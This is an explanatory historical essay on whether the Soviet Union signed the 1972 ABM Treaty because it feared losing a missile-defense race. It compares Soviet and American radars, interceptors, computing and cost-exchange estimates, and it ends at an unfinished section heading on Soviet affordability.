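# Did the Soviet Union sign the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it feared losing a missile-defense race?

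## What did the 1972 treaty stop, and what has to be explained?

President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against long-range nuclear missiles and allowed each country two small defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. The treaty came out of the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ran from 1969 to 1972 and also produced a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

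An ABM system uses radars, computers and interceptor missiles to try to destroy incoming warheads in flight. Giving up such a system leaves a country's cities open to attack, yet the Soviet government did so after starting work on missile defense early. The fear-of-losing explanation holds that Moscow signed mainly because it expected to lose a missile-defense race or ruin itself in one. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how missiles fly and what it takes to stop them.

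### How a missile flies and what a defense must do

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in roughly half an hour. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) divides the flight into three phases. Its subject is North Korean missiles, but the physics was the same in 1970. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn and leave a bright plume. In the midcourse phase, which lasts twenty to thirty minutes, the warhead coasts through space. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 kilometers up and at more than seven kilometers a second, and lasts less than a minute.

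An interceptor can usually catch a rising missile only from within about 500 kilometers, so the American and Soviet designers of the 1960s aimed at the two later phases of flight, midcourse and reentry. Midcourse gives the defender the most time, but the warhead is hardest to identify then. With no air to slow them, a light balloon, a strip of foil and a spent rocket stage all follow the same path as the warhead. The atmosphere slows the light objects, which lets the defender pick out the warhead, but only in the last ten seconds or so before it explodes. An interceptor that waits that long must be based close to the place it defends, so it can protect a city or a missile field but not a country.

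The American Safeguard system shows what a missile defense had to do. It followed Nike-X (a heavy defense of cities) and Sentinel (a thin defense of the whole country), and its main job was to protect missile silos. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a long-range radar detected an incoming warhead several thousand miles from its target and predicted its path. A second radar then tracked the warhead and guided the interceptors. The computers had ten to twenty minutes to sort warheads from decoys, discard false targets, assign an interceptor to each real one and set off the interceptor's nuclear charge at the right moment. Safeguard used two kinds of interceptor. Spartan, with a charge of several megatons, worked above the atmosphere at ranges of several hundred kilometers. Sprint, with a charge of a few kilotons, worked inside the atmosphere and reached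 40 kilometers, a distance that a warhead at full re-entry speed covers in about six seconds.

Both interceptors carried nuclear charges because a nuclear explosion can destroy a warhead without a direct hit. When Nike-Zeus, an earlier American interceptor, first engaged an ICBM target in July 1962, it passed within two kilometers. According to the U.S. Army's *A Majestic Bullseye*, that was close enough for a nuclear-armed Zeus to have destroyed the warhead. But high-altitude nuclear explosions ionize the air, so a defender's own interceptors could black out its radar. Safeguard's radars were also few and fragile, and an attacker could target them first.

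Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) then made the attacker's task easier still. They are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The first missile to carry them was the American Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*. The missile carries up to three warheads, and after its main engines burn out, a small liquid-fueled stage maneuvers before releasing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A defender who once needed one interceptor for each missile now needed up to three, before counting any decoys.

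### Second strike and mutual vulnerability

A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's first attack. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, built American planning around it. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defined "Assured Destruction" as the unmistakable ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society "even after a surprise attack". When both sides have that ability, they live in mutual vulnerability, so neither gains by striking first.

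A defense can upset this even though interceptors kill nobody on the other side. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defense that can stop 100 of them. The defense is close to useless against a full attack, because 900 warheads get through. But if the defended side attacks first and destroys 900 of the enemy's warheads on the ground, its defense can stop the 100 left to retaliate. So a defense far too weak to protect a country from a full attack may still be strong enough to protect it from retaliation. This gives a rival a reason to build more missiles and, in a bad crisis, to fire early.

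McNamara made the first half of this argument in public on 18 September 1967, in a speech that the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He said a heavy American system would push the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces until they cancelled out the American advantage. Three months earlier, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, he had argued against missile defense to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

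He had some reason to doubt the argument, which holds only if a first attack can destroy most of the other side's weapons. Missile submarines at sea make that very hard. The argument also depends on what is being defended. Interceptors around missile silos protect a country's ability to retaliate but leave its cities exposed, so they do little to frighten a rival who has no plans to attack first. Silos are also easier to defend than cities, because each is a small, hardened target and the defender can lose some and still retaliate. Safeguard was weak in this role because its radars were much easier to destroy than the silos.

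### The terms

Article I of the treaty commits each side not to deploy ABM systems "for a defense of the territory of ..." (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). It also forbids a "base" for such a defense. The State Department reads "base" to include radars that could support a nationwide system, even if a side built them for another purpose.

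Article III then lists the exceptions. Each side could defend one area around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of at most 150 kilometers and hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The two delegations also initialed clarifications, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). One required the centers of a side's two areas to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart, presumably to prevent it from merging them into a regional defense.

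Much of the treaty's detail concerns radars. Large radars take years to build and satellites can see them, while factories can make interceptors fairly quickly, so a limit on radars gives each side warning if the other starts building a larger defense.

- Around the capital, each side could have ABM radars in no more than six complexes, each at most three kilometers across.
- At the silo field, each side could have two large phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once) and eighteen smaller ones.
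- Elsewhere, the agreed statements capped phased-array radars at a "potential" of three million, meaning average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters. A radar that emits 30 kilowatts through a 100-square-meter antenna sits exactly at the cap. Space tracking and treaty verification were exempt.
- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for running a battle overhead.

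Article V banned developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. It also banned launchers that fire several interceptors at a time or reload rapidly, and an agreed statement extended the ban to interceptors with several independently guided warheads. Without those rules, a side could have stayed within the limit of 100 launchers and still multiplied its firepower. Each side could keep up to fifteen more launchers at test ranges.

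The two governments checked each other's compliance with satellites and other technical means, promised not to interfere with them, and set up a joint commission for disputes. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The American delegation stated in advance that a failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years might count as grounds for leaving. When President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, as the Atomic Archive's page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records, he instead cited the threat of missile attack by smaller hostile states.

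The main dates are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 1961 | A Soviet interceptor destroys the warhead of a medium-range missile in a test |
| 1962–63 | Construction of the ABM system around Moscow begins |
| June 1967 | Kosygin resists American arguments for ABM limits at Glassboro |
| 18 September 1967 | McNamara announces the Sentinel system |
| 17 November 1969 | SALT opens in Helsinki |
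| 1970 | Minuteman III, the first missile with MIRVs, enters service |
| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty |
| 3 July 1974 | A protocol cuts each side to one site |
| 23 March 1983 | President Ronald Reagan calls for the program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative |
| 13 June 2002 | The United States leaves the treaty |

### The puzzle

Soviet work on missile defense began long before 1972. *40 Years Back a Soviet Antimissile Made First-Ever Ballistic Interception* (Nikolayev, 2001) dates its start to August 1953, after a group of military leaders appealed to the country's leadership. As late as 1960, according to a CIA chronology of Soviet statements, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his defense minister were saying that no means of fighting ballistic missiles existed. In March 1961, the military fired a missile from the Kapustin Yar range on the lower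 Volga, and an interceptor hit its front section over Kazakhstan. *40 Years Ago Russians Proved That Ballistic Missiles Are Vulnerable* (RIA Novosti, 2001) calls this the world's first such interception. It came more than a year before the Nike-Zeus test, but the target was easier because a medium-range warhead arrives much more slowly than an intercontinental one.

The Moscow system, which the Soviet military called the A-35, followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), calls it the world's first working ABM system. The plan was for eight complexes with 16 interceptors each, 128 in all. Construction slowed in 1968, and by 1969–70 the builders had finished four complexes with 64 interceptors. Podvig (2017), in *Missile defense in Russia*, puts the completion of the system in the early 1970s. The system could not protect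 Moscow from a US attack because its designers had planned for only six to eight ICBMs, a number that was reasonable when they conceived it in 1959 but far too low ten years later.

Still, Moscow had a head start in missile defense, a working system, and leaders who had described such defenses as purely protective. It was also spending heavily on defense against bombers and eventually had more than 10,000 interceptor missiles, although American officers were confident their bombers would get through. The Soviet government was willing to pay for defenses of doubtful value, yet it accepted a near-ban on missile defense.

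The treaty let the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system, since it allowed 100 interceptors around the capital and the Soviet Union had 64. The Soviet Union gave up the freedom to expand. The United States gave up more that was already under way. It finished only one of about twelve planned Safeguard sites, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut it down by 1975 because a single site had little military use. American intelligence reportedly expected the Soviet Union to have 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980 without a treaty, which is hard to reconcile with a building program that had stalled at 64 of a planned 128. Nobody can say how much the treaty really prevented. But if the Soviet Union gave up only future expansion, its reasons for signing depend heavily on what its leaders expected that future to bring, including whether they feared losing a race.

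It consists of four separate claims:

1. The Soviet Union was behind the United States in the radars, computers and interceptors that a nationwide defense would need.
2. Soviet leaders knew this.
3. They thought the race was unaffordable.
4. These beliefs moved their decision to sign.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Engineers can lag without their political leaders noticing, particularly in a system as secretive as the Soviet one. The claim about cost could be true even if the Soviet Union were not behind. If an extra warhead is much cheaper than the means of stopping it, a missile-defense race is a poor investment even for the side that is ahead, and a government that understands this may want a treaty even if it does not fear losing. The claim about the decision is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that Soviet leaders acted on their pessimism,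 and that evidence has to be weighed against their other reasons for signing. The United States also signed the treaty, though it had no comparable reason to think it would lose.

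## How far behind was the Soviet Union in radars, computers and interceptors?

When the two countries signed the treaty, the Soviet Union was behind the United States in radars that could guide many interceptions at once and in short-range interceptors, both of which a defense against a large attack would need. It was probably behind in computers too, although the evidence for that is thinner. Much of the gap opened in the early 1960s, when American engineers dropped a design that could handle only a few warheads at a time and started again. Soviet engineers built a system of roughly the older kind, and its interceptors were in place around Moscow when the treaty was signed, while the United States had no finished site.

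### Radars

A dish radar has one beam, and motors have to turn the antenna to move it, so it cannot closely follow two warheads in different parts of the sky at once. A phased array has no moving parts. Its face holds thousands of small elements, and the beam points in whatever direction their waves line up. If neighboring elements are a distance *d* apart, delaying each one's signal by *d* sin θ / *c* relative to the last (where *c* is the speed of light) tilts the beam by the angle θ. With elements 5 centimeters apart and a tilt of 30 degrees, the delay is less than a tenth of a nanosecond. Because only these delays have to change, the beam can jump between objects almost instantly and track many by returning to each in turn.

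The American Nike-Zeus system of the early 1960s used separate radars for the target and the interceptor, and each could track only one object at a time, so ten simultaneous interceptions would have required ten pairs of radars. According to *NIKE-X System*, a chapter in Bell Laboratories' history of its missile-defense work, adding more pairs was not a cost-effective answer to a growing Soviet missile force. Nike-X therefore switched to phased-array radars, as did its successors, Sentinel and Safeguard.

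Safeguard's long-range radar, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, had a single fixed face. In an experiment that the Air Force's Aerospace Defense Command requested in 1976, it tracked a total of 6,931 objects over twelve hours. Satellites are easier to follow than warheads hidden among decoys, but a dish that followed one object at a time could not have tracked nearly as many. The Missile Site Radar, which guided the interceptors, had four faces with about 5,000 elements each, on a concrete building with walls four feet thick, according to *Missile Site Radar*, from the same Bell history.

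The Soviet Union could also steer radar beams electronically. Its Dunay radars, which NATO called Dog House and Cat House, used this method for long-range tracking. Only Dog House, near Moscow, was in service in 1972. It covered roughly north and south, and Cat House, which covered other directions, entered service only in 1978. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that missiles from some directions might have escaped detection. A chain of radars called Hen House gave early warning from farther out.

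The Moscow system's weak point was at its launch sites. *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (O'Connor 2009) describes a set of three radars for each group of eight interceptors, two to track missiles and one for guidance. This set, which NATO called Try Add, resembles the Nike-Zeus arrangement and probably let each group engage one target at a time. The system had eight groups, which would mean about eight engagements at once, close to the six to eight missiles its designers had planned for. It could attack only as many targets as the Try Add sets could handle, even if Dog House could track more.

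### Interceptors

The Soviet interceptor, Galosh, had a solid-fueled first stage, a liquid-fueled second stage and a range of about 350 kilometers. It was designed to destroy warheads above the atmosphere with a nuclear explosion. Estimates of its yield range from one megaton to several. According to O'Connor, its designers first planned a small charge and later settled on one megaton, which let the system work with less accurate guidance. Galosh was roughly the Soviet counterpart of the American Spartan, but in 1972 the Soviet Union had deployed nothing like Sprint, the American interceptor that worked inside the atmosphere.

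This was a serious gap because decoys travel with the warheads in space and can look much like them on radar, as *Radars for Ballistic Missile Defense Research* (Ingwersen and Lemnios, 2000) explains. A defense that works only in space has to fire at everything or guess which object is real. If nine convincing balloons accompany each warhead and the defense fires one interceptor at each object, 64 interceptors are enough for only six warheads. A large nuclear explosion can destroy several objects if they are close together, but an attacker can spread them out.

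A short-range layer of missile defense can wait for the air to separate many of the decoys from the warheads. William Davis, a senior official in the US Army's missile-defense program, described how this works at a 1979 symposium. Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs published the papers as *U.S. Arms Control Objectives and the Implications for Ballistic Missile Defense* (1980). Warheads leave visible wakes in the air, which help a radar pick them out, but above about 60 kilometers chaff (clouds of thin metal strips that reflect radar) may still block its view. Because of this wait, the short-range system that the Army developed after Safeguard had about 15 seconds between detection and impact.

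Two layers also multiply each other's effect. In Davis's example, each layer lets 20 percent of warheads through, so the two together let through only 4 percent. That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, but the same decoy or blackout might defeat both. An attacker can also build heavier decoys, about a tenth of a warhead's weight, that behave like a warhead well into the atmosphere. Davis listed recognizing such decoys among the main problems that Safeguard left unsolved.

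Soviet engineers understood the value of a second layer. According to O'Connor, the Aurora project for a national missile defense would have paired a long-range interceptor with a short-range one, but the government canceled it in 1967. The S-225, a mobile system with two kinds of interceptor, was never deployed. Work on a two-layer replacement for the Moscow system began in 1968, but its short-range interceptor, which resembled Sprint, did not go on combat duty until 1995, about twenty years after Sprint was in place in North Dakota. The technical gap was probably shorter than that, because a country limited by treaty to 100 interceptors has little reason to hurry.

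### Computers and software

Missile defense happens too fast for people to run by hand. *Data Processing System*, another chapter of the Bell history, describes how Safeguard's computers did everything from tracking warheads to guiding interceptors, while people released the nuclear weapons, watched the system and could take over if necessary. In the early 1960s, even the best large American computers could not have handled the attacks that planners had begun to expect.

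The M-40, the computer behind the Soviet interception of 1961, performed 40,000 operations a second. Davis put the requirement for the U.S. Army's short-range system of the 1970s at tens of millions of instructions a second, several hundred times as many. Because the M-40 was more than a decade older and guided one interceptor to one target, this ratio does not measure the gap in 1970. It does show how much more computing a defense against a mass attack required than a single successful test.

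Software also took a lot of labor. According to Davis, Safeguard's programs took 7.6 person-months per thousand instructions. At that rate, one person would need more than 600 years to write a program of a million instructions. The program would also have to work the first time, in a battle nobody could fully rehearse.

The evidence about Soviet computing is indirect. According to O'Connor, engineers found during development that the Moscow system could handle missiles with one warhead but had trouble with MIRVs. In 1971 the system reached only preliminary operational status, with an upgrade planned. The trouble with MIRVs could have come from the computers, the radars or the lack of a short-range layer, so it does not show how far behind Soviet computing was.

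| Part | Soviet Moscow system, 1972 | American Safeguard design |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range warning | Hen House radars near the borders | Perimeter Acquisition Radar, one fixed face |
| Tracking and running the battle | Dog House, covering two sectors | Missile Site Radar, four faces |
| Guiding interceptors | Try Add, a set of three radars for each group of eight launchers | Missile Site Radar |
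| Interceptor above the atmosphere | Galosh, about 350 km | Spartan, several hundred km |
| Interceptor inside the atmosphere | None | Sprint, 40 km |
| Status | 64 launchers around Moscow | Under construction in North Dakota |

### What the Moscow system could stop

The system shrank at nearly every stage. The first plan, from 1960, had 32 launch sites, and by 1964 the designers had cut that to 16. A later plan called for 128 interceptors, but the system ended up with 64, although work had begun on all eight complexes.

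In the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts estimated that those 64 could probably stop about 45 objects near Moscow, counting decoys as well as warheads. They assumed that the defenders would fire an interceptor, check whether it had worked and fire again if it had not. The system could not reload quickly. Fifteen Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each would use up its capacity even without decoys. The analysts concluded that the system would be useful at best against an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country. In *Soviet ABM Developments*, the CIA likewise judged that it could handle a simple Chinese attack.

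A Soviet government memo from 1985, partly reproduced in Podvig's *Very modest expectations* (2012), gives a lower estimate still. An upgraded version of the system was on duty by then, and according to the memo it could stop "a single ballistic missile from some directions", plus up to six shorter-range Pershing II missiles from West Germany. Podvig thinks that "single" probably meant one warhead. The two estimates may count different things, since the American one covers decoys and the Soviet one may describe a warhead together with its decoys. American analysts still seem to have rated the Moscow system more highly than the Soviet government did.

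### Where the Soviet Union was ahead

The Soviet interception of March 1961, one of eleven successes in its test series, was a real achievement. The interceptor, the V-1000, carried no nuclear charge. According to O'Connor, its explosive threw out 16,000 tungsten-carbide balls in a disc, so it had to pass very close to the target. A nuclear charge would have allowed Nike-Zeus to miss by two kilometers the next year, a far wider margin than the V-1000 had.

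The Soviet test system, however, reached that accuracy by using three precision radars, placed 150 kilometers apart in a triangle, to guide an interceptor to a single target. That works well on a test range, but building enough of these triangles to meet hundreds of warheads would have been enormously expensive. The Moscow system replaced this method with nuclear charges and a simpler radar layout.

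The Soviet Union had also deployed far more defensive launchers than the United States. At the 1979 symposium, Albert Carnesale of Harvard compared the two sides in 1969 and described a clear Soviet lead. The Soviet Union had 64 launchers for missile defense and about 10,000 for defense against aircraft. The United States had none for missile defense and fewer than 500 for defense against aircraft.

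American officials worried that the Soviet lead would grow. The CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* (1965) estimated that the Soviet Union could defend 20 to 30 areas by 1975. Many officials also feared that it could convert its anti-aircraft missiles, especially the long-range SA-5, into missile defenses. The Soviet Union had deployed the SA-5 widely, and if the Hen House radars could feed it data on incoming warheads, the country might gain a national defense without the years of visible construction that a new system would need.

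This fear had some basis. O'Connor reports that the Soviet military tested the SA-5's missile against ballistic targets in 1973 and accepted a nuclear-armed version for missile defense in 1975. But the missile was slow for the job and would have depended on distant radars that an attacker could destroy. American and other Western analysts had also often mistaken anti-aircraft launch sites around Leningrad for missile defenses in the early 1960s, because the missile meant for those sites looked much like the V-1000.

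By 1969 some American analysts no longer worried about Soviet missile defenses. In a top-secret memorandum of 22 May 1969, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), a staff officer argued that the United States had already built or planned enough forces to overwhelm a far larger Soviet defense than the intelligence agencies expected, and that Washington therefore had little need for more intelligence about the Soviet system.

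### Would Safeguard have worked?

A lead in components does not mean that the United States could have defended itself. Carnesale wrote that no plausible number of Safeguard sites could have protected Americans against the more than 1,000 warheads the Soviet Union could already deliver in 1969. Critics at the time pointed to decoys, radar blackout and the small number of radars. Safeguard's defenders replied that an imperfect system could still help to deter an attack if it forced the Soviet Union to use more warheads on American missile silos or left Soviet planners unsure how many silos would survive.

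Nobody could settle the argument by experiment. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the air and in space, so engineers could not detonate the interceptors' nuclear charges or see how the radars performed after such explosions. *SAFEGUARD System Evaluation*, also from the Bell history, gives other reasons. The Pacific test site had no Perimeter Acquisition Radar. The program had built only a limited engineering model before the first full one, in North Dakota. The test site also could not come close to producing the number of objects in a real attack, and its software lacked the battle-planning functions. The expense of live tests limited how many the Army could run.

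The tests did show that individual interceptions worked. Davis wrote that firings at White Sands, New Mexico, and Kwajalein in the Pacific had proved that a "bullet could, indeed, hit a bullet". He also called Safeguard a highly successful program that had met its operational requirements, but he was an official of the program's successor, and those requirements were narrower than what critics asked of the system. The United States was therefore ahead in a technology that might have protected some missile silos but could not have protected the country.

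### A lead of five to ten years

At the 1979 symposium, E.C. Aldridge and Robert Maust of the defense consultancy System Planning Corporation also put a figure on the overall gap. They wrote that the United States had led by five to ten years in missile-defense technology in the late 1960s, but did not explain how they derived the number. At that time the United States spent about $400 million a year on developing missile-defense systems and another $100 million on advanced research. Aldridge and Maust estimated Soviet effort by calculating what the Soviet development programs would have cost in the United States, and arrived at roughly half the American level.

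By 1980, by the same method, the Soviet Union was outspending the United States on development by perhaps five to one. Aldridge and Maust concluded that the American lead had eroded substantially and that the Soviet Union might even be ahead in some areas. This was their own estimate, not a joint finding of the symposium's 35 participants. The Army's missile-defense office had paid for the symposium, and many participants wanted a larger American program, which reports of Soviet progress helped to justify. Pricing Soviet work at American costs also measures effort rather than results.

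Later American assessments support the view that the United States was ahead but cast doubt on whether its lead was shrinking. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Defense Department judged in 1988 that Soviet missile-defense programs were about ten years behind similar American ones. It also described the upgraded Moscow system as no more advanced than Safeguard, which American engineers had developed in the early 1970s. A gap of five to ten years around 1970 is therefore plausible, but that range is wide and nobody has shown how to calculate the gap.

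### What Moscow could have known in 1972

Some of the strongest evidence of Soviet weakness dates from after the treaty. Nobody could know in 1972 that the replacement for the Moscow system would not go on duty until 1995. The 1985 memo describes a later version of the system, and Aldridge and Maust were looking back from 1979. These sources help establish how far behind the Soviet Union was, but they cannot show what its leaders believed when they signed.

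Soviet leaders had their own test results. In 1967 they canceled Aurora, and a Defense Ministry commission decided against building the Moscow system in full, partly because it could not cope with MIRVs. Soviet leaders could also read about the American program in *Ballistic-Missile Defense*, a 1970 article that described Safeguard's aims, radars and interceptors. The American debate of 1969 was also public, so people in Moscow could read about Safeguard's strengths and about the many American scientists who expected it to fail.

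Davis repeated a common view that Safeguard's success was largely responsible for Soviet agreement to the treaty. But the North Dakota site did not reach full operation until October 1975, so only its tests and its promise could have impressed Soviet leaders in 1972. Sidney Graybeal and Daniel Gouré, also of System Planning Corporation, made a more careful version of the argument at the same symposium. The Soviet Union had not yet flight-tested a missile with MIRVs in 1969, so Safeguard looked more capable against Soviet missiles than the Moscow system did against American ones. Graybeal and Gouré suggested that Moscow might have seen an enlarged Safeguard as an adequate national defense against the Soviet missile force of the time. If so, Soviet leaders worried more about a possible expansion of Safeguard than about the system already under construction.

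## Could the Soviet economy have paid for a missile-defense race?

American officials estimated in 1966 that a full Soviet missile defense would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. The Soviet Union could probably have afforded that over ten years, but it would have bought little lasting protection, because an attacker could usually offset a useful defense on either side for less than the defense cost. Moscow therefore had a good financial reason not to build a large defense, but a weaker one to sign a treaty, because it could instead have responded to an American defense by adding missiles.

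### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the attacker's cost of getting one more warhead through a defense, divided by the defender's cost of stopping it. If the extra warhead costs $5 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below one favors the attacker, because the defender must spend more than the attacker to stay as safe as before.

The ratio tends to favor the attacker because a long-range missile can reach any city, while a short-range interceptor can protect only one. Suppose a country has ten cities, each with its own interceptors, and every interceptor destroys one warhead. If the attacker adds ten warheads, it could aim them all at any one city, and the defender would not know which until it was too late to move interceptors. To stay as safe as before, the defender has to add ten interceptors at every city, or a hundred in all. Even if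 an interceptor costs only a fifth as much as a warhead, the defender spends twice as much as the attacker, a ratio of 0.5.

Long-range interceptors weaken this argument because one battery can cover several cities. McNamara told President Johnson that about a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole United States some coverage. If one battery covered all ten cities in the example, ten more interceptors would be enough. But Spartan worked in space, where decoys are hard to tell from warheads. If nine convincing decoys accompany each warhead, the defender needs a hundred interceptors again.

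### Planning a defense when the attacker moves last

In the early 1960s the U.S. Army presented a study that showed Nike-X saving many American lives. Glenn Kent was then an Air Force officer working for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) faults the study for assuming that Soviet planners would send two missiles at each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys. The defending battery would fire two interceptors at each of the 20 objects, using all 40 of its interceptors. If each interceptor had an even chance of working, the target had a 56 percent chance of escaping both warheads.

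Kent objected that the Army had in effect assumed the United States would move last. The Soviet Union would, because its planners could watch the United States build its batteries and then change their targets. They could send a third missile, which would arrive after a battery had run out of interceptors, or attack undefended cities instead.

He found a way to plan for this in the work of Robert Prim and Thornton Read, two analysts at Bell Telephone Laboratories. A Prim–Read defense makes the number of warheads an attacker needs to be sure of destroying a target proportional to the target's value, such as its population, rather than trying to stop every warhead. Each warhead aimed at a defended target then destroys the same amount on average, so the attacker gains nothing by learning where the interceptors are.

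If a defender wants an attacker to need four warheads to destroy a city of one million people, each warhead should destroy a quarter of the city's value on average. The first must therefore have a one-in-four chance of getting through. The second matters only if the first failed, which happens three times in four, so it needs a one-in-three chance (1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4). By the same reasoning, the third needs a one-in-two chance, and the defender lets the fourth through. If an interceptor works half the time, the first warhead takes two interceptors, the second 1.59 and the third one, for a total of 4.59. Because a real battery cannot fire a fraction of an interceptor, later analysts adjusted the method to whole numbers.

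In general, the number of interceptors is

I = ln(*p*!) / −ln(1 − *k*),

where *p* is the price, *p*! is *p* × (*p* − 1) × … × 1, and *k* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target. Protection gets steadily more expensive. A price of ten takes 21.8 interceptors, so raising the price two and a half times takes almost five times as many interceptors. Nine decoys for each warhead multiply every one of these numbers by ten.

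Kent applied the method to a simplified country of 200 million people spread over 1,600 target areas. Without a defense, 400 missiles could destroy the areas where half the people lived. With about 11,000 interceptors around the 625 most populous areas, the attacker would need 1,000 missiles to do the same damage. The defender would therefore need about 18 interceptors for each missile the attacker had to add.

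Prices from the period give a rough idea of which side would spend less in that exchange. The heavy version of Nike-X that McNamara described in 1966 would have had 8,500 interceptors and cost $19.4 billion, or about $2.3 million for each interceptor with its share of the radars. Eighteen interceptors would cost about $41 million. A cost formula in the Defense Department's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) gives about $17 million for a Soviet ICBM with a 4,000-pound payload. The missile would therefore cost about 0.4 times as much as the interceptors, although these prices come from different studies and Kent's country was only an illustration.

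### What American analysts concluded

Kent led the 1964 study of how much the United States would have to spend to keep a given share of its people alive while the Soviet Union spent money to kill them. It found strongly diminishing returns. If the country already had fallout shelters, $25 billion of missile and bomber defenses would raise the share of Americans who survived an attack by 400 Soviet missiles from about 52 percent to about 77 percent.

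The study also compared the two sides' spending on everything from shelters to submarine hunting. In the published version, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's was about 1.25 if the United States wanted 70 percent of its people to survive and 0.6 if it wanted 90 percent. Kent writes that those figures relied on the official exchange rate between the ruble and the dollar, and that the briefing to McNamara used corrected figures of about 0.5 and 0.17. (Kent's own numbers are the inverse of these because he divides the defender's cost by the attacker's.) But the Defense Department's study states that it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had made them, which is hard to reconcile with Kent's explanation 44 years later.

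The discrepancy matters because, in the published figures, the defender had the advantage at 70 percent. Even 70 percent did not impress McNamara, who, according to Kent, remarked that critics would point to more than 60 million dead. He concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race and should seek a treaty limiting nationwide defenses. If the richer country expected to lose on cost, Soviet poverty cannot be the main reason that missile defense was a bad investment.

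In his 1966 memorandum to Johnson, McNamara estimated how much the Soviet Union would have to spend on mobile land-based missiles to offset an American missile defense. The amount depended on how many Americans Moscow thought it had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter an attack.

| American deaths Moscow thinks it must threaten | Soviet cost of offsetting each dollar of American defense |
|---|---|
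| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

The attacker therefore had a large advantage only if a modest level of destruction was enough. If Moscow wanted to be able to kill 66 million Americans, offsetting the defense would have cost more than building it. McNamara still judged that the Soviet Union had the money and technology to respond and certainly would. He estimated that defending 25 cities would cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 15 million if the Soviet Union did nothing. If it added 200 mobile missiles, deaths would rise back to 90 million.

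The figures for a Soviet defense would have been worse, mainly because it would have faced a larger attack. McNamara expected the United States to have 6,931 missile warheads in mid-1976, partly because of MIRVs, and the Soviet Union to have between 1,083 and 1,608. Defending cities would also have protected a smaller share of Soviet citizens. The Defense Department expected more than half of Americans to live in 53 metropolitan areas by 1970, while 500 Soviet cities would hold less than 40 percent of the Soviet population. Soviet industry, however, was concentrated in smaller areas, so destroying a given share of it took fewer warheads.

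### What the systems would have cost

On 16 January 1964, William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, over lunch that a major missile-defense system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. He suggested that both countries give up such systems. Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* quotes the passage from Dobrynin's memoirs. Foster wanted to persuade Dobrynin, so he had a reason to stress the expense, but his figure was in line with the Pentagon's.

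| Date of estimate | System | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Nike-Zeus around 35 areas | $13–14 billion |
| January 1964 | "Major" ABM system, as Foster described it | At least $15–20 billion |
| 1966 | Nike-X, 25 cities | $9.9 billion |
| 1966 | Nike-X, 50 cities | $19.4 billion |
| 1966 | Light Nike-X, a forerunner of Sentinel | About $4 billion |
| 1966 | Full Soviet system | $20–25 billion |

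Apart from Foster's figure, these estimates come from McNamara's memorandum. The 1966 figures for Nike-X exclude development costs, and he warned that past experience suggested the two city defenses would cost 50 to 100 percent more than estimated. He also expected cities without interceptors, such as Tampa and Birmingham, to demand them once New York and Washington had them. He thought a defense against the Soviet Union would eventually cost about $40 billion over ten years. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), an American presentation to the NATO allies, gave a range from about $4 billion to $40 billion.

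A defender would also have to keep replacing what it had built. McNamara observed that if the United States had bought Nike-Zeus in 1959, it would have had to tear out most of the system almost before it was working to make room for Nike-X. Safeguard produced only one short-lived site, in North Dakota. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) puts the program's cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars, which is roughly $6 billion at 1972 prices.

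### Could Moscow have afforded it?

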